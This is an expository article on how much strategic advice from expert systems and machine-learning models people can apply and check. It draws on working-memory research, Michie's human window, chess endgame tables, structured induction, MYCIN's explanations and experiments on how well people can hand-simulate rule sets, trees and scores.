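# How Much Strategic Advice from AI and Expert Systems People Can Apply and Check

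## Strategies, advice and the limits of working memory

Strategic advice from a computer is output that a person uses to decide what to do, such as a chess program's recommended move, a warning on a doctor's screen that two drugs interact, or a chatbot's plan for raising a shop's sales. Expert systems, programs that applied the working rules of medical and other specialists, gave such advice in the 1970s, and far more of it is available now. People still have much the same memory and the same hours in the day as they had then. How much of the advice they can use depends partly on its form and partly on psychological limits that researchers have been measuring since the 1950s.

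A *strategy* is a rule that fixes what to do in every situation that can arise in a task. A *strategy representation* is the form in which somebody writes that rule down. Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the difference. The player who moves first can face 2,423 positions in which the game is still open and it is that player's turn, so a complete look-up table has 2,423 rows. Four of them might read:

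| Position | Move |
|---|---|
| Empty board | Centre |
| Own mark in the centre; opponent's in the top left | Bottom right |
| Own marks in the centre and bottom right; opponent's in the top left and top right | Top middle |
| Own marks in the centre, bottom right and top right; opponent's in the top left, top middle and bottom left | Middle right, which wins |

A strategy for the same player also fits into three rules:

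1. Complete a line of three if there is one to complete.
2. Otherwise, block any line that the opponent could complete next.
3. Otherwise, take the centre; if it has gone, a free corner; if the corners have gone, any free square.

A player who moves first and follows these rules never loses. A piece of advice is the strategy's output for one situation, which is either one row of the table or the square that the three rules give for the current board.

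### Learning, following and checking

People can learn a strategy and apply it later from memory, follow it while looking at it, or check whether it is right. These activities have different limits, and a representation that suits one may be useless for another.

A telephone directory may have hundreds of thousands of entries, far too many to memorize, but a child can use it because alphabetical order cuts each search to a few turns of the page. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and a beginner can learn them in an afternoon. But White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 positions after one move apiece, and no one can search by hand from there to the end of the game. So a person who knows the rules perfectly still cannot work out from them whether a recommended opening move is the best one.

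Some advice is also harder to check than other advice. A beginner can confirm in seconds that a chess program's recommended move gives checkmate, but a strong player may be unable to confirm a recommendation to give up a pawn for pressure whose benefit appears thirty moves later.

The three rules for noughts and crosses have a flaw of this sort. Suppose the second player follows them. The opponent opens in a corner, the second player takes the centre, and the opponent takes the opposite corner. There is nothing to complete or block, so under the rules the second player takes a corner. The opponent then takes the last corner, which blocks the second player's diagonal and threatens two lines at once, so the second player loses. An edge square would have saved the game. Somebody could learn the rules in a minute, follow them perfectly and play many games as second player before meeting that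 line. Being able to carry out a strategy is no evidence that it is correct, which matters for over-reliance, the habit of following machine advice when it is wrong. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave the name "human window" to the range of representations that people can both carry out and understand.

### Seven items, and what counts as an item

All three activities use working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. Its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal (silent repetition), according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

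The well-known estimate that working memory holds about seven items comes from Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller found that the amount of information people can hold in memory varies with the kind of item. A bit of information is the amount needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, and people can repeat back about seven of them, or 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits. A 23-bit limit would allow only two or three such words, but people can repeat back more.

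Hayes tested the prediction by reading lists aloud at one item per second. People recalled about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits of information, and about five words, which carry roughly 50. The number of items fell by about half while the information in them rose more than fivefold. A more elaborate experiment by Pollack gave essentially the same result. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of *chunks*, which are groups of items that memory treats as one unit. For example, someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters FBICBSIBMIRS has four chunks to remember instead of twelve.

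If the limit applies to chunks, people can hold more in memory by making each chunk bigger. Sidney Smith tested this by teaching volunteers to regroup binary digits, so that 101 becomes 5, 000 becomes 0, and 18 binary digits become six ordinary ones. After five or ten minutes of study, everyone's span rose, but by less than the regrouping should have allowed, and the shortfall grew with the size of the groups. Miller attributed the shortfall to lack of practice, because people lose part of the next group while they are still translating the current one. Smith then drilled himself for much longer and could recall about 40 binary digits in a row.

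The same should hold for a strategy compressed into a code. The code saves working memory only once the reader can decode it almost without thinking, and until then decoding is an extra task.

### Why later estimates are nearer four

Miller never put much weight on the number seven. In emails from 2000, published in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015), he recalled knowing even in the 1950s that some measures gave only about four. He also repeated the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's remark that Miller had "the right idea, but the wrong number".

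Cowan (2000) argues at length for the lower figure in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*. He says a span of seven reflects both the capacity of short-term memory and the techniques people use to extend it, such as rehearsing part of the list or grouping items as they arrive. For example, telephone numbers have six to ten digits, but we break them into groups of two to four. To measure the capacity alone, an experimenter has to prevent people from using these techniques.

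One way to test the limits of working memory is to show people too much too fast. In 1960 George Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could report about four letters, whatever the size and arrangement of the array. Another way is to keep people busy. Cowan and colleagues had volunteers play a rhyming game on a screen while a voice read out digits they were supposed to ignore. Now and then the game disappeared and the volunteers had to recall the last list. Thirty-five adults got an average of 3.51 digits in the right place, however long the list was, compared with 5.43 when they were free to listen.

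In a third kind of experiment, Luck and Vogel showed people coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then showed the squares again and asked whether one had changed colour. Answers were nearly perfect for up to three squares, slightly worse for four and much worse beyond that. Bars that differed in size, orientation, colour and the presence of a gap were no harder to remember than bars that differed in only one of these. The limit was on the number of objects, and extra features of an object added little or no difficulty.

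Experimenters turn such answers into a capacity with a short formula. Suppose a person retains *k* of *N* squares and guesses about the rest. Let *H* be the share of real changes that the person detects and *C* the share of unchanged squares that the person recognises as unchanged. The guesses cancel out when the two are added, which leaves

*k* = *N*(*H* + *C* − 1).

With eight squares, *H* = 0.75 and *C* = 0.70, the estimate is 8 × 0.45, or 3.6 squares.

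Juan Pascual-Leone, whose theory of mental development puts adult capacity at up to seven units, objected that in estimating four, Cowan counted only the facts a person holds in mind and left out the attention that the procedure for using them requires. Cowan replied that Pascual-Leone's tasks gave people time to rehearse and regroup the items. Morra, Patella and Muscella tested both positions in five experiments, reported in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024). In Pascual-Leone's task, people first learn nine pairings of a visual feature with a key, such as red with one key and square with another. They then see figures that combine two to eight of these features and have to press every key that applies.

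The results partly supported both sides. Showing the coloured squares for longer raised the estimate, as Cowan would expect, but showing the combined figures for longer did not. The figures also gave an average one unit higher than the briefly shown squares. Morra and colleagues conclude that the two tasks draw on the same capacity, and that the squares task uses one unit of it for the procedure. The one-unit gap could have other explanations. If they are right, a person applying a rule needs working memory for the rule as well as for the facts that go into it.

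Researchers also disagree about what happens past the limit. On one account, as *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes it, memory has a fixed number of slots and anything over that number is lost. On the other, all the items share a common resource, so each added item makes the rest less precise. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that as word lists grew longer, people mixed up the words on the list but very rarely produced words that had not been on it. With a list of if-then rules, I would expect the equivalent error to be attaching a correct action to the wrong condition, although Oberauer tested words, not rules.

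### Variables that a person has to consider together

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argued that people are limited more by how many things they have to relate to one another within a single decision than by the number of items. A shopping list of ten items is easy to deal with because the shopper can take them one at a time.

Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and three colleagues tested the idea in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, if people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, that is a two-way interaction. If icing changes how much stronger the preference is, the interaction is three-way, and so on. The researchers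 chose this kind of problem because nobody can solve it one variable at a time.

The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this type of data. Each problem consisted of bar graphs and an incomplete verbal description, which the participant had to complete to match the graphs. To vary complexity rather than quantity, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars and about as many words.

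Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." Although the experiment did not measure this, Halford worried that people under time pressure at work may slip into a simpler version of the task that leaves out some variables, and so make the wrong decision.

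A test of thirty people on one type of puzzle is narrow evidence for a general limit of four variables, though the participants' experience makes it unlikely that they failed because the graphs were unfamiliar. The limit applies only to problems that can't easily be split into parts. A rule with five conditions that all modify each other exceeds it, but a checklist of twenty independent questions doesn't, because each question can be answered separately.

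### Expertise and the size of chunks

A designer could not use even a firm limit of four chunks to decide how long a set of rules can be, because the size of a chunk depends on the reader. Miller's example was the telegraph operator, who at first hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, then words and whole phrases. Cowan cites work by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon on chess players, which found that experts hold larger chunks than other players, but not more of them. A beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns as separate pieces, but an experienced player sees them as one chunk, a castled king.

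Large chunks take time to build. To join items into a new chunk, a person has to hold them all in mind at once, so on Cowan's account each step can combine only about four items. The new chunk takes up a single place in working memory and can become part of a larger one. There seems to be no upper limit on how large a chunk can grow, but nobody can skip the steps. An expert's compact summary may therefore be useless to a newcomer who has not taken them.

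Working memory capacity also varies among people, apart from any differences in expertise. In the experiment with ignored digits, individual adults' capacities ranged from about two to almost six items. A rule set that suits the average person will therefore be too much for some users.

### Cognitive load theory

In the late 1980s, the educational psychologist John Sweller based a theory of teaching on these limits. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, and Sweller's theory separates the load that comes from the task itself (*intrinsic* load) from the load that comes from its presentation (*extraneous* load). A dosing rule with four interacting conditions has a high intrinsic load however it is presented. If two of the conditions are on a different page, the reader has to remember them while reading the others, which adds extraneous load. Later versions of the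 theory include a third category, *germane* load, for the effort of building lasting knowledge.

The distinction is useful because the two loads have different remedies. A better layout can reduce extraneous load, but intrinsic load falls only if someone simplifies the strategy or the reader becomes more expert. The theory also predicts that novices will learn more from studying worked solutions than from attempting problems unaided, and teaching experiments have confirmed this. For expert learners the advantage can reverse, and the detailed guidance that helps novices can hinder them.

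The main objection to cognitive load theory is that the different kinds of load are hard to measure separately. Researchers use people's ratings of their mental effort or record how much their pupils widen, but both methods measure only the total load. Supporters of the theory can therefore argue in a circle, attributing any improvement with a new display to less extraneous load and any decline to more. Errors and time taken are a safer basis for choosing between forms of advice, because comparing them doesn't require knowing which kind of load has changed.

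## Chess endgame tables, early expert systems and the human window

Chess endgames, the last stage of a game when only a few pieces remain, are small enough for a computer to solve completely. A programmer can then write the same perfect strategy in several forms and test what people can do with each. Donald Michie chose to study endgames for that reason, although he was worried about the programs that ran factories and power stations.

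### Queen against rook at Toronto

By 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed every position that can arise when one side has a king and queen and the other has a king and rook. Thompson's table held the best play for both sides in about 4 million positions, not counting mirror images. The side with the queen can win from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters can normally count on doing so against any human opponent.

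At a computing congress in Toronto that year, two International Masters tried to demonstrate the win. They were Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. They played the side with the queen against a computer that took its defence from the table, and after many attempts neither had won. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes Michie's account, in which the two players wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but neither the program nor Thompson could tell them. The table contained moves but not aims such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

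Their failure suggests that what masters knew about this endgame was enough to win only against human defenders, though two players at one demonstration are a small sample. The table also contained the best moves for the queen's side, so Berliner would have won if he had looked them up, even without understanding any of them.

### Four programs for the same endgame

Michie wrote about the human window in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1982). Van Emden and Vellino explain the idea by comparing four programs that could play queen against rook perfectly.

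The first is Thompson's full table, which would fill 10,000 pages if printed like a telephone directory with 400 entries to a page. The second is a full search, which stores little more than the rules of chess and works out each move by following every line of play to the end of the game.

The third program is a shortened table. For each move *m*, the programmer collects all the positions in which *m* is the best move,

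pos(*m*) = {*p* : the table pairs *p* with *m*},

and looks for features that mark those positions off from the rest. One rule that tests for these features can then replace the whole set.

The fourth program shortens the search. A chess expert divides the endgame into subgames, each with a goal that makes the rest of the game easier to win. The program uses rules to choose the subgame that suits the position, then searches only as far as that subgame's goal. This saves a lot of searching because the number of lines of play grows exponentially with depth. If each player always has ten possible moves, searching 12 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means following 10¹² lines. Searching four subgames of three moves each means following only 4 × 10³, or 4,000.

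| Program | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person follow the reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | Yes, by looking up the position | No, because each entry is a bare move |
| Full search | No, because the lines of play overwhelm memory after a few moves | Yes, because it uses only the rules of chess |
| Rules from positions to moves | Yes, if there are few enough rules | Only if the features mean something to a chess player |
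| Rules from positions to subgames | Yes, if the subgames are few and short | Yes |

The human window covers the programs for which both answers are yes. It includes good versions of the last two, but a programmer can easily write one that falls outside it. For example, if an expert divided the endgame into hundreds of subgames, each would still make sense, but there would be too many for anyone to use.

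Van Emden and Vellino also argue that the last two programs make the best use of a computer. The full table needs the most memory and the full search needs the most processing, so in an idealised market the cheapest computer able to play the endgame would run something in between. They find it suggestive that the programs suited to the cheapest computer are also the ones that contain humanlike concepts. But a chess experiment described below had already shown that a program can use a computer efficiently and still make no sense to a person.

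### The rolling mill at Hoogovens

Nobody needs to supervise a program that plays an endgame perfectly. Michie's example of a program that did need supervision came from the Dutch steel company Hoogovens. In its hot-strip mill, a series of rollers made slabs of steel thinner and thinner. Each roller had to turn faster than the one before, and a wrong speed could stop the whole line at great expense.

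Operators controlled the speeds at first, then the company gave the job to a computer. When the results were still unsatisfactory, it kept the operators on as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a fault. But they could not understand how the line behaved under computer control. They were tempted to intervene when the computer was running as accurately as its designers intended (under-reliance). Once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when it was necessary (over-reliance).

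Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, adds that the mill's productivity dropped abruptly in 1975 and fell below that of plants with traditional controls. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the programs. It recommended displays that would help them predict the mill's performance and understand the computer's decisions, instead of showing only the current state of the process.

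Both accounts come from Hedley Voysey's 1977 article in *New Scientist*, and the fall in output at one mill may also have had other causes. A readable program might not have been enough either, because operators have to decide while the steel is moving. An explanation that takes five minutes to follow would come too late, even if operators could understand it.

### One unreadable tree, or nine small ones

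Programmers usually built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. The work was slow, and Shapiro reports that one finished rule per person per day counted as adequate progress. The largest sets of rules built this way had not grown much beyond 2,000, while one estimate put a chess grandmaster's store of patterns at 50,000. Experts make good decisions but often cannot explain how. They find it easier to give examples, so researchers wrote programs to extract rules from them.

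One of these programs was ID3, by Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney. It produces a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. ID3 builds a tree from a small set of examples and tests it on the rest. If the tree gets any wrong, ID3 adds some of them to the set and builds a new tree from scratch, repeating this until it finds no more errors.

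Quinlan tried ID3 on the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. The tree had to recognise positions in which the side with the rook had a move that would guarantee capturing the knight or giving checkmate on its next turn. Masters can need half a minute to judge such a position, and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan described the positions by 49 features, and ID3 took 34 seconds to build a tree with 177 nodes (questions and verdicts) from 715 examples. The tree ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken months. But Michie wrote in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) that the tree was "completely opaque" to a chess master who looked at it. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh found the same with other chess problems.

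Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student there, looked for a way to keep such trees readable. His main test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against a king and rook. There are 209,718 legal positions with White to move, and the task was to identify the ones White can win. No chess book that Shapiro consulted covered this endgame.

Shapiro's method, *structured induction*, has five steps:

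1. The expert lists the features that matter most for the decision.
2. If a programmer can't easily write a short test for a feature, the feature becomes a smaller problem, and the expert splits it up in the same way.
3. Starting with the smallest problems, the expert supplies example positions with the right answers, and ID3 builds a tree for each problem.
4. The expert tries further examples on the tree and corrects it. If two examples have identical features but different answers, either one answer is wrong or the features are inadequate.
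5. The finished tree gets a name, and the tree above it uses that name as a single feature.

The last step resembles chunking, because a player who already knows what "a good delayed skewer" means can treat it as one item. In a skewer, the rook attacks the king along a line and captures the piece behind it when the king moves away. The top tree for the pawn endgame has just five questions:

| Question, in order | Verdict if yes | Positions decided |
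|---|---|---|
| Can White capture the rook safely? | Won | 21,391 |
| Does Black have a simple way to delay the pawn's promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a good delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

The second question leads to a tree with five questions, including whether White's king is in check and whether Black threatens checkmate. The complete solution has nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes in all and no more than seven different features in any tree.

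For comparison, Shapiro had ID3 build 50 single trees from the same basic features, without the expert's divisions. They were just as accurate, averaged about 96 nodes and took 15.5% less computation to run. The readable version was slightly larger in total, so size can't explain the difference in readability. Its small trees are easier to follow because each is a short list of questions. At nearly every question, one answer gives the result and the other leads to the next question, so the reader has little to remember.

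The expert's divisions also reduced the number of examples that ID3 needed, from about 175 to 61. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the divisions, its trees were right for only 72% of positions on average, compared with 62% for calling every position won.

Shapiro concluded that people can process decision trees if they are simple lists of no more than about seven tests. The experiments are weak evidence for that number because he set the limit at seven features in advance and did not compare it with eight or ten. Miller's limit of about seven items in short-term memory doesn't support it either, because someone reading a list of questions doesn't have to hold them all in mind. Most of the evidence that the trees were readable came from people who had helped to build them. Shapiro thought the rules could serve as a teaching manual but did not measure how much a pupil could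 learn from them. Researchers later replaced the human window with a measurable *cognitive window*, which sets separate limits on how complex a taught strategy is and how much work it takes to apply.

Unlike Thompson's table, the trees show only whether White can win, not which move to make, so they are not a complete strategy for playing the endgame.

### How expert systems answered "why" and "how"

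Michie held that a program was not an expert system unless it could explain its decisions in terms an expert would recognise, even if those decisions were good. The usual explanation was a replay of the rules the program had applied.

The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It had several hundred if-then rules. To test a possible conclusion, MYCIN looked for rules that would establish it and asked the doctor for any facts they needed. A doctor who wanted to know the reason for a question could type "why" and see the rule that MYCIN was trying to apply. Typing "why" again showed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the doctor could ask "how" and see the rules that led to it.

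Shapiro's chess program could print each question and its answer, and for one position the printout ran to 19 questions. A shorter version left out every question that made no difference to the result. It listed four facts about the position, then the conclusion that Black could delay the pawn with a double attack, and therefore that White could not win. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion who had supplied many of the examples, preferred this version to two longer ones. But the full printout was better for finding mistakes in the program. The rules still misjudged 15 of the 209,718 positions after Kopec's examples, and Shapiro used the full printout to correct them all in under two hours.

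MYCIN's rules proved less useful for teaching. William Clancey, also at Stanford, built a tutoring program called GUIDON around them and found that students had trouble understanding and remembering the rules. The rules gave correct advice but left out much of the reasoning behind it. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently, but the rule did not include this reason. Without it, a student can't judge when to break the rule, for example when treating a life-threatening infection might justify the risk of stained teeth.

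The replay also left out the strategy behind the order of the questions. One of MYCIN's rules checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. The rule's author chose that order so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but on the screen the two conditions looked like unrelated medical facts. Clancey later helped build NEOMYCIN, a new version that stated the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts.

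Shapiro ran into a related problem in chess. In two of the example positions, Black had already checkmated White. The program correctly classed both as not won, but it never used the test for checkmate. It classed one of them as not won because White's king stood on a8, the pawn's promotion square, which gave Black time to stop the pawn. A replay of the program's steps would have been accurate but would have misled a beginner, because the game was already over.

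A person can follow every step in a replay of MYCIN's reasoning without learning why its rules are right. Human-intelligible here means having reasons that a person can follow, so MYCIN's rules were only partly intelligible, even though each was a readable sentence.

### Tasks for which nobody has found a window

According to van Emden and Vellino, Michie thought researchers should find out for each task whether a human window exists and, if it does, design the program to fit inside it. This position is more cautious than assuming that every task worth supervising has a window and that designers can therefore always insist on a program its supervisors understand.

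Some practical tasks do seem to have one. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Illinois compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases. One came from interviews with the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen, and a program derived the other from 307 diagnosed cases. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time and the program's more than 99%. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93%, then adopted the program's rules as his reference material. Michie also describes WILLARD, a system for forecasting severe thunderstorms that divided the problem into 30 small modules, much as Shapiro had done. It could explain its reasoning in full, and in several test cases it compared favourably with the US national storm forecasting centre.

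These examples show that some tasks have a human window, but it is much harder to show that a task has none, because someone may yet find a better representation. The chess masters Shapiro consulted believed nobody could ever write complete rules for his pawn endgame from expertise alone. He produced a complete set with a computer's help, so experts' failure to write such rules unaided is poor evidence that a task has no window.

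Michie later studied harder endgames with the cognitive psychologist Jean Hayes-Michie. Their report to the US Army, *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), uses the term "ultra-complex domains" for problems so complex that no effective human concepts exist for them and experts can't construct any. Their first candidate was the endgame of two bishops against a knight. Chess books had held that the defender was safe in a famous configuration of pieces, but another of Thompson's tables showed that the bishops win even against that.

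A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, set out to learn how to win the endgame. He had prolonged access to the table while he studied, and he divided one of its winning lines into five phases. His magazine, *EG*, published detailed descriptions of how to win. Researchers later tested his play and found that he had mastered only part of the endgame.

Roycroft did better than Berliner and Day had done in Toronto, though on a different endgame and after long study. His result suggests that an expert can extract some useful ideas from a table that contains no explanations, but it also shows how much effort this takes. One person's partial success can't show whether a better teacher or a better set of concepts would have filled the gaps.

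Michie and Hayes-Michie responded by choosing an endgame they thought even less accessible, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases or describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked for their comments to stay private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the others, but grandmasters may ignore a demanding letter for many reasons, and a single line of play provides little material for forming new concepts.

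The two researchers hoped that a computer could invent the missing concepts and teach them to people. They tested the idea with Cigol, a program by Stephen Muggleton, on a far easier problem: recognising illegal positions with a king and rook against a king. A user gave Cigol two positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other. In both, the white king was on the c-file (the third column of the board) and the black king on the d-file. Cigol first proposed that every such position was illegal if the rook stayed where it was, which the user rejected. It then proposed a new relation, labelled p39, that linked row 4 to row 5 and row 5 to row 6. The user named it "adjacent".

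Cigol had found part of a useful concept without anyone describing it in advance, but a person had to reject the bad suggestion and recognise what the good one meant. Adjacency is also familiar to every chess player. It was not yet known whether a program could do the same for queen against two bishops, where the concepts would be new to the user as well.

A designer who can't find a complete strategy inside the human window may still find one that is right nearly all the time. Shapiro's other endgame was king and pawn against king, and one of its trees determined whether the pawn could run safely to promotion. Removing two tests for special cases cut the tree from 17 nodes to 13, and it still gave the right answer in 99.998% of the positions it classified. In the rook endgame, the rules were about 99% correct after four weeks of work, and finding and correcting the remaining errors took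 another six weeks.

Michie's original idea of a window was more demanding, since all the programs he compared were complete and correct. Relaxing that requirement brings more tasks within people's reach, but it creates a new problem for the supervisor. The early version of the rook rules misjudged 1,918 positions, and a player could not tell from the rules which ones they were.

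## How the size of a rule set affects people's ability to run it

Shapiro never tested his limit of about seven questions to a list, but later researchers gave people rule sets of different sizes and recorded their speed and mistakes. Participants had the rules in front of them and didn't need to memorise them. They usually had to *simulate* the rules, which means working out by hand what the rules would output for a given case. Simulation tests whether a representation is human-executable.

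### A decision set, a decision tree and a linear score

Suppose a small lender has to decide whether to lend to an applicant who earns £20,000 a year, has held the same job for six years and has never missed a payment.

A *decision set* is a collection of independent if-then rules. The lender looks for the one that fits:

- Has missed a payment: refuse.
- Has never missed a payment and earns at least £25,000: lend.
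- Has never missed a payment, earns less than £25,000 and has at least five years in the job: lend.
- Has never missed a payment, earns less than £25,000 and has under five years in the job: refuse.

The third rule fits, so the lender makes the loan.

A decision tree turns the same conditions into a series of questions. Suppose an applicant has not missed a payment, earns less than £25,000 and has been in the job for five years. The lender asks about missed payments, then income, then time in the job, and makes the loan. If the applicant had missed a payment, the lender could have stopped after the first question.

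A *linear score* multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. The lender might give two points for every £10,000 of income and one for every year in the job, take off five for each missed payment, and lend to anyone who scores eight or more. This applicant scores (2 × 2) + (1 × 6) − (5 × 0) = 10 and gets the loan. The lender has to do the same arithmetic for every applicant, even when the answer is obvious. *Logistic regression*, a standard statistical method, adds a step that turns the score into a probability.

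The rule set and the tree represent the same strategy, but the score is a different one. Somebody earning £25,000 after two years in the job would be accepted under the rules but refused under the score.

### Lines, terms and new concepts

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested decision sets on 600 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens, or the medicines that suited them, so nobody could use outside knowledge. Participants saw the rules, some facts about an alien and a suggested meal or medicine, and had to check whether the suggestion followed from the rules.

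The researchers wrote the rules themselves to vary one kind of complexity at a time. They changed the number of lines (from two to ten), the number of terms in each line's output, the number of newly defined concepts (from one to five) and how often the relevant conditions appeared. One newly defined concept was "windy", which described an alien that was coughing or checking the news, and the reader needed that definition to apply a later line. In other versions, the researchers wrote "checking the news or coughing" in place of the name.

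The same group then recruited 900 more people for *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which added two tasks to the checking task. In the first, called simulation, participants worked out a suitable meal or drug themselves. In the second, they said whether the verdict on a suggestion would change if one fact about the alien were different, for instance if it were anxious instead of hoarse.

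The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to the time people took to answer correctly. The second column comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the longer account of the 2019 experiments. Each pair of figures covers the recipe and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | 2018, checking only | 2019, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
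| One more term in each output | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |
| One more appearance of the relevant conditions | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

Some of the smaller figures could be due to chance, including those for extra terms in 2018 and for repeated conditions in 2019. New concepts had a clear effect in both years. In 2019, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The gap was much less clear in 2018, when the same increases added 18 to 34 seconds for concepts and 26 to 30 for lines. New concepts therefore add the most time per item, but a long enough list can add as much in total.

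Naming concepts slowed people down in both years, although the researchers had expected it to save time by making later lines shorter. Shapiro had also named parts of his chess strategy, but chess players already knew what a skewer was. Readers didn't already know what a "windy" alien was, so they had to find the definition, remember it and go back to the rule. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines may also have made the rules harder to scan.

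Accuracy hardly changed with complexity. In the 2018 study, longer rule sets led to slightly more mistakes in the medicine version, and extra concepts led to slightly fewer, perhaps because they made people concentrate. In the 2019 study, none of the kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and analysed only the 367 of 900 who passed a set of practice questions. The result applies to people who could already use a decision set, and to sets of about ten lines or fewer.

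The type of task affected accuracy more than the size of the rule set did. People made significantly more mistakes on the questions about a changed fact than on the simulation questions. Checking a suggestion also generally took longer than working out an answer, by 4 to 16 seconds on average. One reason may be that any suitable combination of food or drug types could answer a simulation question, while a person checking a suggestion had to look up the particular items in it. The checking question also came first in each round, when people had less practice. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people can check advice faster than they could produce it.

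### Running a tree, a score and a small neural network by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared decision trees with two models that require arithmetic, logistic regression and a small neural network. Each participant ran all three. The network calculated linear scores in layers, changing negative results to zero before passing them to the next layer. A worksheet with blanks took participants through the arithmetic, and they could use Google as a calculator for the last step. The answer was always yes or no.

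Participants then had to answer a "what if" question, which asked for the answer for a slightly different input. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for repeating the sums. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and then argue about how much a small change in the facts would alter it.

A thousand people took part, and the researchers analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had fully tried.

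| Model | Right on the first input | Right on "what if" | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question, and the 54% for the network's "what if" question was statistically indistinguishable from that. The other scores also overstate how many people could do the task, because some correct answers were probably guesses. If everyone who could not do the task guessed at random, and a share *c* of all answers were right, then the share of people who could do it was 2*c* − 1. On the first input, that share was 54% for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. So even with a worksheet, perhaps only one person in four could run a linear score reliably.

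These people did much worse than the participants in the alien experiments, who were usually right. Selection probably explains part of the gap, since Slack and colleagues excluded 7% of their participants and Lage and colleagues excluded 59%. If an organisation can't choose or train the people who will use its rules, the less selective experiment is the better guide.

Decision tables can be easier to use than trees. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees, written rules and decision tables on a credit-scoring problem, using tables in which exactly one entry fits each case. Business students classified cases, checked statements against the model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The students, who had never used any of the formats before, did best with the tables.

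Tables are unlikely to keep this advantage as the problem grows. A complete table for three yes-or-no conditions has eight entries, but one for ten has 1,024 unless some can be merged. A tree can leave out questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant.

### Counting operations

A tree with 50 questions and a score with ten weights have no common unit of size. Slack and colleagues proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a particular input. At each question in a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a verdict and chooses a branch, which makes three operations. The researchers show one tree in which one input reaches its verdict after five questions and another after ten. The first takes 17 operations and the second 32. Both totals fit the formula

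operations = 3*d* + 2,

where *d* is the number of questions on the way to the verdict. The same tree can therefore be easy for one case and hard for another.

People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell with more operations for trees but showed no trend for the other two models, perhaps because the operation counts for those models varied less. People consistently failed on the largest networks, and some spent more than half an hour on a single one. Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people struggle with models of more than 100 operations.

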